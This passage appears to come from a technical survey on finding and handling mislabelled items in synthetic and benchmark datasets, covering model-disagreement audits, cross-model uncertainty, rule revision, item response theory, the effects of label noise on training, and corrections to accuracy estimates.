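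| Result of the audit | Leading models disagreed | All twelve missed the key | All twelve matched the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions audited | 445 | 107 | 60 |
| Key wrong | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| Key outdated | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Another answer equally defensible | 15 | 22 | 0 |
| Question ambiguous or flawed | 39 | 24 | 0 |
| All objections that survived | 60 (13%) | 65 (61%) | 0 |

Unanimous disagreement with the answer key was a much stronger sign of a wrong label than a split among the models. The audit found the key plainly wrong on 17% of the questions that all twelve models missed, but on less than 1% of those that divided the leading models. In the divided group, the audit upheld 385 of the 445 keys, so most of those questions were hard but correctly labeled.

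However, rejection by every model was not a reliable sign of a wrong key. Among the questions that every model missed, 19 had a wrong or outdated key, while 46 were ambiguous, flawed or open to another defensible answer. Among the questions that divided the models, the corresponding numbers were 6 and 54. A reviewer who replaced the key whenever every model rejected it would often be choosing between defensible answers or trying to fix a question that has no good answer.

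One of the unanimous misses is a question about whether counting antral follicles predicts the outcome of fertility treatment better than a woman's age and hormone level. The key is "maybe", and all twelve models answered "yes". Several other unanimous misses also depend on whether a study with a qualified finding supports "yes" or "maybe". If the rules don't specify which answer applies, every model may choose the same one, and an ambiguous item then produces the same vote pattern as a wrong label. Other unanimous misses had typing errors in the options or referred to a missing figure.

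Checking whether the models agreed on a replacement helped a little. On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the key, and the audit flagged 59 of those keys (63%). On the other 13 questions, where the models' answers were more scattered, it flagged six (46%).

The main weakness of this evidence is that the auditor was a language model. It may make the same mistakes as the twelve models, especially where they all agree on one answer, in which case it would mark a correct key as wrong. No clinician checked whether its objections were right. The questions came from medical examinations, research abstracts and a question bank, not from a generator. Keys written by a generator could well include a higher share of plain errors, so the proportions in the table are a guide to the vote patterns but not an estimate for synthetic data.

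### Uncertainty within a model and between models

Instability in one model and disagreement among several can go into a single measure. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, separate a model's uncertainty into two parts. Let *s*(*a*, *b*) be the similarity of two answers, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. Sample several answers from the model of interest, here the generator, and several from each of the other models. Then:

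- within-model uncertainty = 1 − the average of *s* over pairs of the generator's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − the average of *s* over pairs of one generator answer and one answer from another model
- between-model uncertainty = total uncertainty − within-model uncertainty

The between-model part is therefore how much more similar the generator's answers are to each other than to the other models' answers. Hamidieh and colleagues call the first part *aleatoric* uncertainty, which other researchers often attribute to the data, and the between-model part *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the choice of model.

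For an item with fixed labels, *s* can be 1 if two labels match and 0 if they don't. The table applies the formulas to five situations with possible labels A and B.

| Situation | Generator's answers | Other models' answers | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the generator has a misconception | Always A | Always B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All models share the misconception | Always A | Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
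| Ambiguous item, every model wavers | Half A, half B | Half A, half B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous item, every model has a fixed preference | Always A | Half the models always A, half always B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard item, half the models are wrong | Always A | Half the models always A, half always B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the measure with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summarising. Llama-3-70B judged which answers were correct. Between-model uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones best when within-model uncertainty was low, meaning that a model kept giving the same answer, and less well as the model became less consistent. Other researchers had proposed consulting a second model only when the first gives inconsistent answers. This result suggests that such a rule would miss the wrong answers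 a model keeps repeating, which a second model is best placed to expose.

The combined measure also beat within-model uncertainty alone when both used the same total number of answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the chance that a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one rose from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The measure doesn't distinguish ambiguous items from wrong labels. The last two rows of the table have identical scores, although the generator's label is defensible in one and may be wrong in the other. Hamidieh and colleagues found the same problem in their data. Between-model uncertainty rises when models don't know the answer, but also when a question has many correct answers and each model gives a different one. It worked well on translation and conversational questions, where the models mostly gave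 the same correct answers, and poorly on news summaries, which allow many good versions.

Low between-model uncertainty doesn't prove that an item is clear either. In the third row, between-model uncertainty is zero even though every model is uncertain between the same two labels.

### Disagreement over sound labels

Strong models often disagree even when the labels are sound. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared many models' recorded answers on two established multiple-choice benchmarks. Pairs of models with accuracy above 60% gave different answers to 16–38% of MMLU-Pro questions and 17–32% of GPQA questions. Every model ran with the same prompts and settings and without random sampling, so the differences were not chance variation between attempts.

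Newer models disagree less on some material. In the medical study, the four leading models split on 445 of 3,076 questions, or 14%. A developer can estimate the normal disagreement rate for a generator and judge by running both on human-labelled items of similar difficulty. Only disagreement above that rate suggests a problem with the synthetic items, and the problem may be ambiguity rather than wrong labels.

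A classifier's low confidence in a label is no better as a sign of ambiguity. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, compared the flags from confident learning with labels that an earlier project had collected from many people for each CIFAR-10 test photograph. The score for human uncertainty is 1 minus the official label's lead over the most popular alternative. If 80% of people choose the official label and 15% choose the most popular alternative, the lead is 0.65 and the score is 0.35. A score of 1 means the two labels tie, and 2 means everyone chooses the same alternative.

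More than 30% of the flagged photographs scored zero, meaning that every person had chosen the official label, and more than 75% scored below 0.5. So people found most of the flagged photographs neither mislabelled nor especially ambiguous. This is partly because most official labels in this collection are right, which leaves few real problems to find. But the result also shows that a picture can confuse a classifier even when it is obvious to people.

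### Changing the rules and labelling again

Reviewers can use votes and confidence scores to find disputed items, but someone still has to read the reasons given for the labels. Sometimes those reasons show that the dispute is about the labeling rules rather than the item.

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts annotators' explanations for inference labels into eight kinds of reasoning, such as factual knowledge or the absence of a detail from the premise. In one example, two annotators both relied on a detail being absent from the premise, but one chose neutral and the other chose contradiction. They understood the text in the same way but disagreed about what a missing detail implies, which a clearer rule could settle.

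In one of the two datasets, the average overlap in annotators' reasoning was nearly the same when they split evenly over the label (0.60) as when they all agreed (0.62). In the other, which contains the VARIERR annotations, the overlap fell from 0.76 when they all agreed to 0.56 when they split evenly. The share of disputes that a better rule could resolve may therefore differ considerably between datasets.

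A developer can find out by changing the rules and seeing what happens:

1. For each disputed item, have a model write the strongest case for each proposed label, citing the relevant words in the item and the rule that applies.
2. Show all the cases together, in random order and without marking the synthetic label, to an expert or to a judge that has proved reliable on such comparisons. Ask which cases hold under the present rules.
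3. If more than one case holds, write a rule that decides between them, or add the missing information to the item.
4. Have the judges label the item again in new conversations, with the revised rules but without the earlier labels or arguments.

Suppose the items are messages to an online shop, and the labels include "complaint" and "refund request". One customer writes, "I paid extra for express delivery and waited nine days. What are you going to do about the fee?" The generator chose "complaint", and two of three judges chose "refund request". Both labels are defensible because the rules don't say whether a request for money has to be explicit. The developer adds a rule that an implied request is enough, and all three judges then choose "refund request". The disagreement came from the gap in the rules, so the generator's label wasn't wrong when it was chosen, but it needs changing under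 the new rule.

Suppose another message reads, "The parcel was soaked, but the book inside is fine, so no need to send any money." If the generator labelled it "refund request", that label is wrong with or without the new rule, so the judges should reject it in both rounds.

A dispute can also remain after the new rule is added. If the arguments for the two labels depend on different readings of the same words, as with a message that could be sarcastic or sincere, the item itself is ambiguous, and the developer can rewrite it or accept both labels. If one argument contains a factual mistake or a faulty calculation, the question was more likely too hard for some of the judges.

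A bad rule can also increase agreement. A rule such as "when in doubt, choose neutral" will make the judges agree but hide real differences between items. An expert should therefore decide what the categories are meant to capture before seeing which labels a new rule would change. The developer should also relabel a sample of similar items that were not disputed, because the generator and the judges may have agreed on them only by filling the gap in the old rules in the same way.

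## Deciding what to do with flagged items

A developer can delete a flagged item, replace its label with the judge's answer, send it to an expert, accept several labels for it, or leave it alone. The table applies each choice to the earlier set of 1,000 items, 50 of which have wrong labels. The check flagged 100 items, including 40 of the 50 mislabelled ones. These results assume that no item is ambiguous, that the judge's answer is right on those 40, and that the expert makes no mistakes.

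| Choice for all 100 flagged items | Items left | Wrong labels left | Effect of the 60 mistaken flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 900 | 10 | 60 sound items disappear |
| Replace with the judge's label | 1,000 | 70 | 60 right labels become wrong |
| Send to an expert | 1,000 | 10 | The expert spends time on 60 sound items |
| Accept both labels | 1,000 | 50, though 40 of those items now also accept the right answer | 60 items also accept a wrong answer |
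| Leave alone | 1,000 | 50 | None |

Replacing the labels gives the worst result here, even though the judge found 80% of the errors. Automatic replacement reduces the number of wrong labels only if the judge is right more often than the generator on the disputed items. The panel in *SynthAVE* met that condition, but the researchers knew this only because an expert had decided every dispute. A developer should therefore adjudicate a sample of the flagged items before replacing the rest.

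Accepting both the generator's label and the judge's label suits an ambiguous item. If only one label is right, accepting both means a wrong answer counts as correct, whether the generator mislabelled the item or the judge flagged it by mistake.

### Training items and test items

The best choice also depends on what the data is for. A training set usually has many similar items, so losing a correctly labeled one does little harm. Nahum and colleagues improved a small model by removing confidently disputed examples, and also by flipping their labels instead. A test set is smaller, and developers use it to compare many models, so each item needs more careful handling. Expert review is usually worth paying for there, and deleting items can change what the test measures.

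Ambiguous items also need different treatment in training and test data. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) searched seven benchmarks for wrong answer keys and found many items with no single best answer. The paper suggests that such items may still be usable for training, where the noise averages out over many examples. In a test, each label counts as the truth, so the same items distort the ranking of models. Test developers can list every acceptable answer, rewrite the item or remove it. For training, developers can also keep the vote shares, so that an item on which annotators split 70 to 30 teaches the model that both labels are possible.

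Leaving flagged items alone is reasonable in a large training set with few, scattered errors. In a test set, it is reasonable only if the errors are too few to affect the comparison, or if the developer adjusts the scores to account for them.

### Hard items with correct labels

All the judges can fail on the same item even when its label is certainly right, because the generator may have built the item around a known answer. For example, it can insert one contradiction into a long contract and write a question about which two clauses conflict. It may also take the answer from a document that isn't given to the judges.

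Deleting every item whose label the judges disagree with could remove many items that are hard but correctly labelled. Zhu and colleagues used questions about simulated videos, with answers computed by programs. Deleting every question that the majority of the models got wrong would have discarded more than half of the questions, and nearly all of those discarded were correctly labelled. The models were small, but the same would happen with any judge if the questions were hard enough.

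Recording where each label came from helps developers decide how to check a flagged item. If a program computed the label, a developer can test the program instead of asking more judges. If the label came from a document, the judges can label the item again with the relevant passage provided. If they then agree with the original label, that suggests the question was only hard without the source.

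Deleting hard items makes a test easier, and more so for some models than for others. Suppose a test has 100 correctly labelled items, and the judge, Model A and Model B each get ten wrong. Model A resembles the judge and shares eight of its mistakes, while Model B shares only two. The last column assumes that when a model shares a mistake with the judge, both gave the same wrong answer.

| | Full test | Disputed items deleted | Disputed items given the judge's label |
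|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Model A | 90% | 98% | 96% |
| Model B | 90% | 91% | 84% |

The two models are equally accurate, but deleting the flagged items puts Model A almost seven points ahead, and relabelling them puts it 12 points ahead. The judge gets a perfect score in both cases.

Some benchmarks keep only questions that few models in a panel can answer. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) proves that this puts panel members at a disadvantage. When the answers used for voting are also the ones scored, a member scores no higher on the questions kept with its own vote than on those kept when an outside model votes in its place. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, members were also at a disadvantage when they answered in another prompt format. When one line of models made up half of the panel, related models that had not voted were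 at a modest disadvantage too.

Deleting disputed items can also inflate the judges' own scores. If the other judges' votes leave an item at the threshold, it stays in the test only if the last judge agrees with the label. A judge's own vote can therefore raise its score on the remaining items but never lower it. Models that will compete on a test should not decide which items stay in it. Publishing scores with and without the disputed items lets readers see how much the deletion changes the results.

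### Human review of every missed item

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used disagreement only to decide which items people should read. They wanted what they call *platinum benchmarks*, tests on which a perfect score is possible. They gave several leading models the questions from fifteen established benchmarks, using random subsets of the larger ones. They then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong.

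If the question was sound but its answer was wrong, they corrected the answer. If the question contradicted itself, lacked necessary information or allowed too many answers, they removed it. If both the question and the answer were sound, they kept the item, however many models had missed it.

They removed 310 of 3,062 questions (10.1%) across fourteen of the benchmarks and corrected the answers to 26 (0.8%). The fifteenth benchmark consists of questions about images. They relabelled all 600 of its selected questions by hand and removed 352, partly because they dropped both images of a pair if either was ambiguous.

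The table shows four of the benchmarks, with the average number of mistakes per model before and after the revision.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Removed | Corrected | Mistakes before | Mistakes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Reading comprehension | 250 | 86 | 4 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
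| Winograd WSC | Resolving pronouns | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Problems in the benchmark caused more than three quarters of the apparent model mistakes on SVAMP, but only about a tenth of those on Winograd. In one Winograd question, a person stirs coffee with a pen, after which "it" is full of ink. Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, failed to work out that "it" is the coffee. Automatically deleting items that most models missed would have removed this valid question, but human review kept it.

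Removals outnumbered corrections twelve to one, so a pipeline that could only change labels would have left most of the defects. Reading comprehension accounted for 193 of the 310 removals, mainly because many of its questions were too open-ended for anyone to list every valid answer. Where a list was feasible, Vendrow and colleagues wrote one, such as accepting both "Salma Hayek" and "Salma Hayek Pinault" as the name of an actress. The revised SQuAD2.0 omits more than a third of its original sample, so scores on it cover a narrower range of questions.

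Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't find a bad item if every model's answer happens to match its key. Reviewers also make mistakes. The revised mathematics questions shared 100 items with MMLU-Redux, a separate expert revision of the same benchmark, and the two revisions agreed on 99 of them. Vendrow and colleagues say that an expert had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one on the remaining item.

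### Response patterns across many models

Reading every item that any model misses takes a lot of time on a difficult test. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) prioritises items according to which models miss them. The method starts from a table of whether each model answered each item correctly.

They assume that a model's total score captures everything the answers reveal about its ability. This implies that a single ability underlies all the items, and that the chance of a correct answer follows the Rasch model from educational testing:

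P(correct) = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *z*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *z* is the item's difficulty. A higher *θ* raises the chance of success on every item, so models that succeed on one item should tend to succeed on the others. A negative correlation suggests that something is wrong with the item. Truong and colleagues measure this in three ways:

- *Item-total correlation* compares success on the item with the total score.
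- *Tetrachoric correlation* compares two items. It treats each right-or-wrong result as a cut through a hidden, normally distributed quantity, and estimates how strongly the two hidden quantities correlate. The method averages this figure over all the other items.
- *Item scalability* adds up the item's covariances with all the others and divides the sum by the amount of variation expected from chance.

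Suppose six models score 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 on a test. On an ordinary item, the top four models match the key, and the item-total correlation is 0.83. On a very hard item with a correct key, only the best model matches it, and the correlation is still 0.65. On an item with a wrong key, only the models that scored 60 and 40 match it, and the correlation is −0.62. A majority vote would flag both the hard item and the mislabelled one, but only the mislabelled one has a negative correlation. An item that every model misses has no variation, so this method can't show whether it is hard or mislabelled.

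Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks, each with recorded answers from 40 to 91 models. They used tetrachoric correlation to select the 50 most suspect items in each benchmark for human review. Precision was 84% (42 of 50 items) on one benchmark and lower on the other eight.

Besides label errors, their definition of a flaw includes ambiguous questions and faults in the automatic grading, such as a program that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a separate trial, OpenAI's o1 model reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions. People confirmed that about 30 were flawed, and 93% of the flaws were grading faults. Those faults should be corrected in the grading program, without changing or deleting the items.

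The assumption that a test measures a single ability can fail. Suppose a test is mostly algebra but has a few questions on Thai grammar, and the models that are best at Thai are worse than average at algebra. The grammar questions will then correlate negatively with the rest, even if their answer keys are right. Truong and colleagues show that negative correlations can arise whenever items draw on sufficiently different abilities. Analysing each subject separately reduces this risk but leaves fewer items for estimating ability.

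The method also needs many different models. Precision on GSM8K rose with the number of models and of organisations behind them, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Using that many is practical for a public benchmark with published results, but expensive for a new synthetic dataset.

Land and Bikel add a ceiling to the statistical model of each item, which is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match the answer key. They fit each item with a ceiling of 1 and again with a ceiling of 0, and flag it if the ceiling of 0 fits better. This distinguishes hard items with right keys from items with wrong keys, because stronger models match a right key more often and a wrong key less often.

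One study used 114 models to rank more than 19,000 items. Among the top 200, excluding items without a clear best answer, 95% were mislabelled. Ranking items by the share of all models that disagreed with the answer key gave 73.5%, and using only the ten best models gave 91.5%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from giving more weight to strong models, which is possible with a far smaller panel. GPT-5.4 supplied the reference verdicts by combining several strong models' judgements, so these figures may overstate precision where strong models share a mistake.

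### Random and systematic errors in training data

In training data, a few consistent errors can do more harm than a larger number of scattered ones. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested this with Laya, a small model that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. Qwen3.8-27B wrote 2,818 training examples and 1,065 held-out test items, and labelled each one again without seeing the intended answer. The pipeline kept only those whose two labels matched.

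Laya scored 86.9% on the held-out items when trained on all the training examples. Khan and Misri then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones. They spread random errors across all the other options, but for confusable errors they always used the wrong option that models trained on the original labels rated most plausible.

| Share of training labels replaced | Change with random errors | Change with confusable errors |
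|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.2 points | Not tested |
| 20% | −3.4 points | −7.4 points |
| 40% | −8.7 points | Not tested |

Khan and Misri had a model from another family label the held-out items to see how many labels might be wrong in practice. It disagreed with the existing labels on 37 of the 1,065, or 3.5%. They interpolated linearly between the clean result and the nearest noisy one, and estimated that errors at this rate would lower performance by about 0.1 points if random and 1.3 points if confusable.

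That thirteenfold difference is too large because the first estimate comes from the run with 10% errors and the second from the run with 20%. Using the 20% runs for both gives 0.6 and 1.3 points. Each noisy result also comes from a single training run, and nobody adjudicated the 37 disputes, so the true error rate is unknown.

The disputes lean towards the more harmful kind. In the 33 that involved a choice between named options, the second model picked the confusable option 16 times, compared with about nine expected by chance. The count fell to 11 when Khan and Misri excluded all disputed items from the data they used to decide which options were confusable, so this is weak evidence.

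Consistent errors do more harm than random ones because a model can learn them as a rule. Suppose 100 messages belong to "login problem", one of twelve topics, and 20 of them have wrong labels. If the errors are random, each of the other eleven topics gets about two, and the right label outnumbers any rival by more than forty to one. If all 20 are labeled "password reset", the ratio is four to one. If those 20 are also all about locked accounts, and only five other messages about locked accounts have the right label, a model can learn to misclassify nearly every locked account. A generator with a misconception produces errors of this kind, so even a low overall error rate can be harmful if the errors all concern one type of item.

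The same effect is stronger in reinforcement learning, because the model is rewarded for matching the answer key. The model almost never gives the same answer as a random wrong key, so that key rarely produces a reward, but a wrong key that matches the model's own mistake rewards that mistake. According to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), wrong keys drawn from the model's own errors lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

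Errors in the program that checks answers show a similar pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final result. A checker that wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python" made training collapse.

Experiments can underestimate the damage from wrong labels if some of those labels are actually right. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore describes a second check to confirm that the model-written answers used as wrong labels were incorrect.

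Deleting suspect examples can work better than leaving them in, even if half of the deleted labels are right, according to a rough comparison based on Khan and Misri's figures. Laya did as well with 2,108 clean examples (87.0%) as with all 2,818. In the runs with 20% errors, 548 labels were wrong. If a check removed all of these along with 548 right ones, its precision would be only 50%, but about 1,720 clean examples would remain, enough for a score of about 85.9%. Leaving the errors in gave 83.5% if they were random and 79.4% if they were confusable.

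Deletion does better in this comparison, but the calculation assumes that the correctly labeled items being deleted are a random sample. Real false alarms are more common among hard items, and losing those may do more harm. Deletion is also riskier in a small dataset. Laya's score fell from 84.8% with 1,413 examples to 79.8% with 564.

### Correcting a score instead of the items

A developer who needs only a model's overall score can estimate the effect of wrong labels without finding them. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They trained a small model to decide whether a free-text answer matches a reference, using a larger model's verdicts as labels. People checked a sample of 3,212 verdicts and agreed with 97.5% of them.

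Let *A*_S be a model's accuracy against the synthetic labels, *ρ* the share of synthetic labels that match the human ones, and *A*_H the accuracy against human labels. With only two possible labels, a prediction matches the human label in two cases. Either the synthetic label is right and the prediction matches it, or the synthetic label is wrong and the prediction differs from it. If matching the synthetic label is independent of whether that label is right, then:

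*A*_H = *ρA*_S + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *A*_S)

With *ρ* at 0.975, an accuracy of 90% becomes 0.975 × 0.9 + 0.025 × 0.1, or 88%. For any *ρ* between 0.5 and 1, the formula moves the score towards 50%.

Under the independence assumption, the model repeats wrong labels as often as it matches right ones. This is plausible for a model trained on the same source of labels, as theirs was, but not for one whose mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels. Suppose 10% of the labels in a two-class test are wrong, and a model gives the correct answer on 95% of the items, whether or not they are labeled correctly. It matches 95% of the right labels and 5% of the wrong ones, so its measured score is 86%. The formula lowers this to 79%, further from the true 95%.

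For such a model, the correction has to go the other way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the standard estimator, which is the same equation that Jain and colleagues solved for the share of valid feedback. With two labels and equal error rates, it becomes:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − (1 − *ρ*))/(2*ρ* − 1)

This gives (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80, or 95%. The calculation assumes the model is equally likely to be right whether or not the key is wrong.

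Neither assumption holds for every model. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. The table applies these two rates to the invented test with 10% wrong keys. The 38% may be lower than the rate at which similar models agree with wrong labels overall, because the method finds labels that strong models reject.

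| Model | Right keys matched | Wrong keys matched | Measured score | True score | *BERT-as-a-Judge* formula | Standard estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the key's errors | 95% | 5% | 86.0% | 95.0% | 78.8% | 95.0% |
| Repeats wrong keys as often as right ones | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 100.0% |
| Repeats many wrong keys | 90% | 78% | 88.8% | 83.2% | 81.0% | 98.5% |
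| Repeats fewer wrong keys | 90% | 38% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 77.8% | 93.5% |

In the last two rows, the worse model has the higher measured score. Neither formula can reverse their order, because each applies the same linear adjustment to every model, which shifts the scores but can't repair a ranking that wrong keys have distorted. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the standard estimator also becomes unstable when the labels are little better than chance, because its denominator approaches zero.

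Adjudicating a random sample avoids both independence assumptions. *Bias and Uncertainty* describes an estimator that starts from a model's accuracy on the adjudicated items and adjusts it for how typical those items are of the full test. In its simplest form, the estimator takes the model's score on the sample against the expert's labels, then adds the model's score on the full test minus its score on the sample, both measured against the original labels.

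Suppose a model scores 86% on a full two-label test. On 300 randomly chosen items, it scores 84% against the original keys and 88% against the expert's. Its estimated score on the full test against expert keys is 88% + (86% − 84%), or 90%. If the expert changed 30 keys, 21 in the model's favour and nine against it, the 95% interval is about ±3.5 points. The developer must repeat the calculation for each model, but the expert needs to label the sample only once.
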